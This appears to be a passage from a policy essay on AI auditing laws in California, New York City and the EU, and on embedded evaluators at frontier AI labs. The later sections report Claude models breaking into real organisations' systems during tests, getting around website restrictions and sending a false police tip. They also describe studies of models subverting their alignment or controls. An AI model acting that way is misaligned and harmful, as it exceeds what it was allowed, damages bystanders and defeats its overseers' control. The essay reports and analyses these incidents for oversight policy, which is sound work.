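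Different organisations could therefore measure the same system differently. The warehouse company's screening software could pass one organisation's test of precision and fail another's test of recall, even if both organisations did their work competently and honestly. Since the company chooses which organisation to hire, it could read their published methods and pick the one whose test it expects to pass. The agency could prevent this by making every organisation report a few common metrics, and the working groups that the law requires would be well placed to choose them.

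Those working groups must include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors and AI safety experts". Requiring competitors presumably stops a single company from writing the standards to suit its own product, but it doesn't stop companies from agreeing on tests that are easy for all of them. The law allows other members but doesn't specify any. It mentions consumer, labour and civil-society organisations only in a list that also includes AI companies, universities and other public agencies, and the agency must consult "as appropriate with any of" them. The agency could invite a union or a job-seekers' association to join a working group, but it doesn't have to, and neither would have the vote that the commission would have given their representatives.

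California does not require companies to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit to sell or use AI there. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. A company that takes part may pay for its own assessment at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This removes the most obvious incentive to pass a client, but assessors can still be swayed by the hope of repeat business. The same problem comes up in disputes over who funds the evaluators of the most capable models.

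In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an auditor has completed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a judge or jury can weigh it with the other evidence. The wording refers to completing an audit and doesn't mention passing it, so a victim's lawyer could presumably use a bad result against the company. The law is much more favourable to injured people than the first draft was, but it gives companies less reason to volunteer for an audit.

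### The arguments for and against SB 813

Supporters mostly cited speed and expertise. The Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warned that technical requirements written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported having the state set goals such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and having qualified experts verify whether systems meet them. Both were commenting on the July bill. The final law gives the state a much smaller role in setting goals, since no public body has to define what counts as safe or accurate enough.

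Supporters could also point out that attempts to require audits have stalled. The same analysis lists several earlier California bills that would have required independent audits of AI, and by July 2026 none had become law with the requirement intact. Trade associations had objected that there were no agreed standards for AI audits and no system for holding auditors to account. A voluntary scheme that supplies both would remove that objection. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. Bogen added that audits work best against a defined set of expectations, which SB 813 has not yet produced.

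Opponents worried about inconsistent rules. TechNet noted that Ohio was considering a similar scheme and Connecticut a pilot programme, and that companies operating in several states might face conflicting versions of "best practice". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, another trade association, also objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. This objection would be serious if the law were mandatory, but companies can stay out of California's scheme unless customers or courts come to expect a certificate.

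OpenAI backed the bill on the day the governor signed it. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, with consistent national standards for assessors, but that California could help establish rules in the meantime. Lehane conceded that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing the risks of their most advanced models. The company had reconsidered some bills it had not previously endorsed, citing a recent jump in AI capabilities.

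Illinois has had a law since July that requires audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that major developers of frontier AI must undergo one every year. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, each developer writes and publishes a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow that framework. Illinois therefore makes the audit compulsory but lets the developer set much of the standard it is judged against.

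### AB 1405 and the auditors themselves

The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day. It regulates the people who carry out audits but specifies little about what they should measure. From January 1, 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California must first register with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit could confirm that the warehouse company has a procedure for checking its software without finding out how many suitable people the software rejects.

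CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the rules on independence. Auditors can't assess their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, although ordinary fees don't count as one. They can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in the matter under audit. An individual auditor also can't seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final version lets them start the day after the audit ends. This weakens the rule considerably, because an auditor who hopes for a job only has to wait until the audit is over to ask for one.

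The auditor's report must give the results, the evidence for them, possible remedies for any deficiency, and the audit's limits, including gaps in the information the company supplied. The last requirement is useful because a clean report means little if the company withheld relevant records. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. An applicant in New York is better off in this respect, provided the employer obeys the law there.

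Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors can't punish employees who report them. Applicants harmed by a badly audited system can report the auditor too, though they will seldom have seen the audit. Licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules instead of the new ones on independence and reporting, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Accountants have long experience of auditing clients who pay them, but their standards developed mainly around financial accounts, and a firm that can verify a company's controls may know little about measuring an AI system's recall.

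### Who has decision authority

The three laws divide the parts of a success criterion differently. The table shows how each would treat a hiring system.

| | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | City department | Developer, guided by the committee's standards | Verification organisation |
| Threshold | None | Mostly the developer, who must justify it | Verification organisation, if it sets one |
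| Who picks the evaluator | Employer or vendor | Developer, usually assessing its own system | The company under assessment |
| Consequence of a bad result | Publication | Developer must fix the system before selling it, and authorities can withdraw it | Whatever the company decides, though a court may consider it |
| What applicants get | Notice and published ratios | Notice, an explanation and a right to complain | Possible consultation through organisations |

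Of the three governments, New York City's has the firmest control over a metric but almost none over the consequences of a poor result. The city has a public mandate for its formula, and employers can't substitute a more flattering one, but an employer alone decides whether a ratio of 0.50 matters. In the EU, elected legislators set the goals and public authorities can stop a system, but the developer and a committee with many industry members make most of the decisions between those two stages. California lets verification organisations choose the metrics but leaves companies free not to use these organisations, so a company that dislikes every organisation's criteria can forgo verification.

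These weaknesses have different causes, and the laws could borrow from each other. New York could add a threshold below which an employer must justify the gap or stop using its software. The EU could require the consultation that its Parliament proposed. California could require audits of systems that decide about jobs, loans or benefits, and require a few common metrics. Each change would add to companies' costs, and a badly chosen threshold could make hiring worse, for example if employers met it by adjusting scores without checking who could do the job.

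None of the three gives applicants or their representatives a vote. The California commission would have given them one. The members for workers and civil society would have held only two of the seven seats, but with the safety researcher and the attorney general they could have outvoted the two AI businesses and the accountant.

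## Outside evaluators of the most capable models

The verification organisations that California's SB 813 provides for will depend on their clients for access. This is a serious limit for the most capable (frontier) models, because some of their risks arise at the developer before any release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies backed a different arrangement, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

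Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants them to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether models do what their developers intend). He cites the precedent of bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Those supervisors answer to a public authority, however, whereas Anthropic invited its own evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority held over it by METR, the nonprofit Amodei named as an example.

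### Four risks and the people they cover

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, calls for mandatory third-party testing of any model above a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft, but only if the model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas.

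A list of risks is also a list of stakeholders, because it determines whose injuries can count against a model.

| Harm | People most at risk | Treatment in Amodei's June proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Organisations that attackers target, and everyone who relies on them | Mandatory test, and the government can block the model |
| Biological weapons | Potentially everyone | Same |
| Loss of control | Potentially everyone | Same |
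| Job losses | Workers and their families | Economic policy |
| Discrimination | Applicants for jobs, loans and benefits | Not among the tested risks |

The tests in the first three rows protect many people who will never use the model, which is more than most companies' consultations do. But a model could pass every test on the list and still rate women's job applications lower than men's.

Amodei takes job losses seriously and suggests tracking them, insuring workers against a fall in wages, giving employers tax incentives to keep staff, and perhaps paying a universal basic income. These measures could help workers a good deal, but none of them would make expected job losses a reason to hold back a model, as the risk of a pandemic is.

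*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by Miranda Bogen and two colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that badly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. Their example is New York City's law on hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Assessing frontier models for only a few risks carries a similar danger. A developer with a clean report on biological weapons can call its model independently assessed, and few customers will ask what the assessment covered.

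### The case for a short list

There are good arguments for keeping the list short and letting specialists write it. A short list can focus on harms that no court can undo, such as a pandemic, and leave out those that people can at least complain or sue over, such as a rejected application. Few people know how to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a longer list would leave them less time to do it. A short list also limits the government's power. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism, and officials who could block a model for any harm they chose to name might block one because they disliked its politics. Amodei also argues that rules written before a risk is well understood tend to produce paperwork and miss the real danger.

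Another argument is that embedded evaluators cannot see everything that matters. Whether hiring software treats applicants fairly, for example, depends heavily on the employer's cut-off and on who applies, and an evaluator in the developer's offices can see neither. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that embedding is most useful for risks that depend on a developer's internal systems and practices. It recommends starting with three areas: how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, those agents' security controls and permissions, and whether the models are aligned.

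This is a convincing reason to leave hiring and lending to other evaluators, if such evaluators exist. At present they barely do, given that the EU has delayed its rules for hiring systems and New York City only weakly enforces its own.

Some everyday harms also begin in training, where an embedded evaluator would be well placed to notice them. Someone with access to OpenAI's training signals in April 2025 could have asked how rewarding thumbs-up clicks would change ChatGPT's behavior. Outside evaluators can do this work. The research group Transluce, for instance, has announced a mental-health evaluation under a standard that several evaluators now share.

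Expertise also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, even for catastrophes. If specialists put the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people at one in 10,000, the average is 100 deaths a year. That is far fewer than road accidents cause, but many people would refuse to accept the risk in exchange for a better chatbot. It would make sense for specialists to design the tests and for a public body to decide which harms to include, reviewing the list every year or so after hearing from unions, civil-rights groups and others.

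### Conditions for working inside a company

Most of the public debate has been about the terms on which evaluators work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation organisations, appeared on September 18 with more than 100 signatories. They signed in a personal capacity and include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Bogen. The letter sets five conditions:

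- **Independence.** Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- **Variety.** Each company should admit several organisations covering different "priority risk areas", and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
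- **Protection.** Companies should not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that will survive such conclusions.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

These conditions would make it much harder for a company to hire a compliant evaluator. But they don't specify who picks the priority risk areas, and none of them gives people affected by an AI system a role in the evaluation. Under the letter's proposal, evaluators would still examine significant incidents of real-world harm, which could include harms nobody had listed beforehand. The letter also describes embedding as a complement to broader oversight, including access for other researchers.

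Anthropic's own terms, which it published in June, tie the evaluator more closely to a list of risks. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes them, they would require a developer to engage at least one independent evaluator to assess the "Enumerated Risks" and publish a review of the developer's own risk report. Apart from confidential details, the evaluator could publish almost anything, including complaints about the developer's conduct. An evaluator who found discrimination could therefore report it, but would have no duty to look for it.

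*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give public authorities real power over developers before a model is released. None of the five headings mentions jobs or discrimination.

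The bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was weaker. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, and The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes its terms. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, although Amodei had called in his June essay for either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, which is very hard when a danger builds up gradually. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic said was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. That wording matters to people outside the federal list because they depend largely on state and local rules.

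Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but asks whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A self-interested company can still write a sensible list of harms, but its list should start a public argument about which harms matter, and so far it has mostly served as the framework for that argument.

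### Who chooses what to examine

The agreements already in force give evaluators some choice within limits that the company accepts. On November 16, OpenAI signed up four organisations, including METR, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of their tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

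The remaining organisation, Apollo Research, describes its work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They will ask whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

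Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose its evaluators well but hasn't kept its chief executive's promise of employee-level access, because each team gets only the access that it and the company agree its evaluation needs. Such limits affect the findings, since an evaluator confined to one training run can't follow a suspicion into another. None of the teams is there to investigate other concerns such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

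METR has examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Its willingness to publish this disagreement suggests that it was not just trying to please the company. Anthropic sets the threshold, and METR gives an opinion on whether a model has reached it.

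Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on developers' decisions. GovAI recommends clear procedures for escalating a serious concern and detailed public reports at least every quarter. A report can embarrass a company, but only someone with decision authority can stop a training run, and none of these agreements is known to give an evaluator that authority.

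### What access has produced

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that outside evaluators' access produces useful results. METR's work at Anthropic shows why the distinction between access and evidence matters. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

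METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic did so because the material could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry if one wants the race to slow down. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what it had to leave out, but readers can't check most of the reasoning. Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who had the evidence were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

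Apollo Research faces a different restriction at OpenAI. It can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers can at least see where information is missing.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes, citing TechCrunch. If another team can repeat a test, the public doesn't have to trust the first team. When secrecy prevents publication, a second evaluator with the same access could check the first one's reading of the evidence. This is a good practical reason for the forum's condition that companies admit several organisations.

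### Who funds the evaluators

Who the evaluator is matters a great deal if readers must take its findings on trust. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the connections of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. Many of them, though not CDT, grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement some of whose donors prioritise preventing human extinction. Bak-Coleman objects that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities then set up evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a grant-making charity before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight.

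Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. Most people would be suspicious if investors in oil companies funded the bodies that checked those companies. Gyges adds that METR has disclosed its staff's strong social ties to employees of AI companies and its use of a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

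An organisation could meet the usual definitions of independence and still owe its existence to donors who made their money in AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The forum's letter rules out ownership, other significant business and payment for results.

Bak-Coleman expects the replies that some of the donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, and answers that the structure is the problem whatever anyone's intentions, and that public trust also depends on appearances. A commenter replying to an earlier critic under the LessWrong post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* offers a better defence. The commenter argues that financial regulators also hire from the firms they oversee, because few other people understand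 the subject, so critics should point to particular bad decisions instead of inferring harm from personal connections. METR's record at Anthropic supports this defence somewhat, since METR publicly contradicted the company and revealed the extent of the redactions.

The defence is weaker for the choice of what to investigate. An evaluator can report honestly on loss of control and never investigate discrimination, because its donors gave money to prevent extinction and its staff joined for the same reason. No single decision would look improper, and the bias would show only in the list of subjects investigated. This is a reason to want evaluators with different funders as well as different methods.

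Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture is outside the philanthropic network that worries Bak-Coleman, and it knows how businesses use AI. But it makes part of its money by helping clients deploy AI, so it may struggle to meet the forum's condition about other significant business with the developer. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists. A public body could distribute a levy on frontier developers without letting them choose the recipients. This would remove both the philanthropic and the commercial ties, but it would need a law.

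### Bystanders of the tests

Evaluation can harm people who have no part in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Handing evaluation to outsiders doesn't remove the danger. An outside partner had built all four tests, and the British government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in its own testing.

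Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. That search missed a batch of records containing a fourth case, from January. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering material for METR. By then, the organisation concerned had gone about seven months without hearing about the case from Anthropic, and it might have waited longer if no outside evaluator had asked for the records. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

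Four cases in 481 million is fewer than one in 100 million. That rate makes testing look almost perfectly safe, and testing would look even safer if the company ran more harmless tests. The rate is of little use to the four organisations, which would want to know what happened, how soon they would hear about it and who would pay for any repairs. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a comment in *Science*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing such incidents but points out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified them.

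A second group of cases was less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions elsewhere. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic judged the real-world impact "minimal".

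Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. The police, as an affected party, applied a different measure and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time, upset a victim's family or point to an innocent person, and these harms are less likely the sooner the police know about it.

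The police complaint could easily become a success criterion for testing. The goal would be for outsiders to learn quickly when a test affects them, the metric would be the number of days between the event and the notice, and the threshold might be seven days. Both the January break-in and the Philadelphia tip would miss that threshold by a wide margin. Counting only from the day the company discovered an incident would make the deadline easier to meet, but it would also give the company a reason not to look for incidents.

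Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. This protects bystanders but makes the tests less realistic, since a model may behave differently on a copy of a website, particularly if it can tell that the site is a copy. The restriction also doesn't cover internal use, the other setting in Anthropic's report. No developer can ask every website owner for permission beforehand. But before restoring live access, Anthropic could agree on a notification deadline with some of the agencies it has already had to contact, and let an embedded evaluator publish how often Anthropic meets that deadline.
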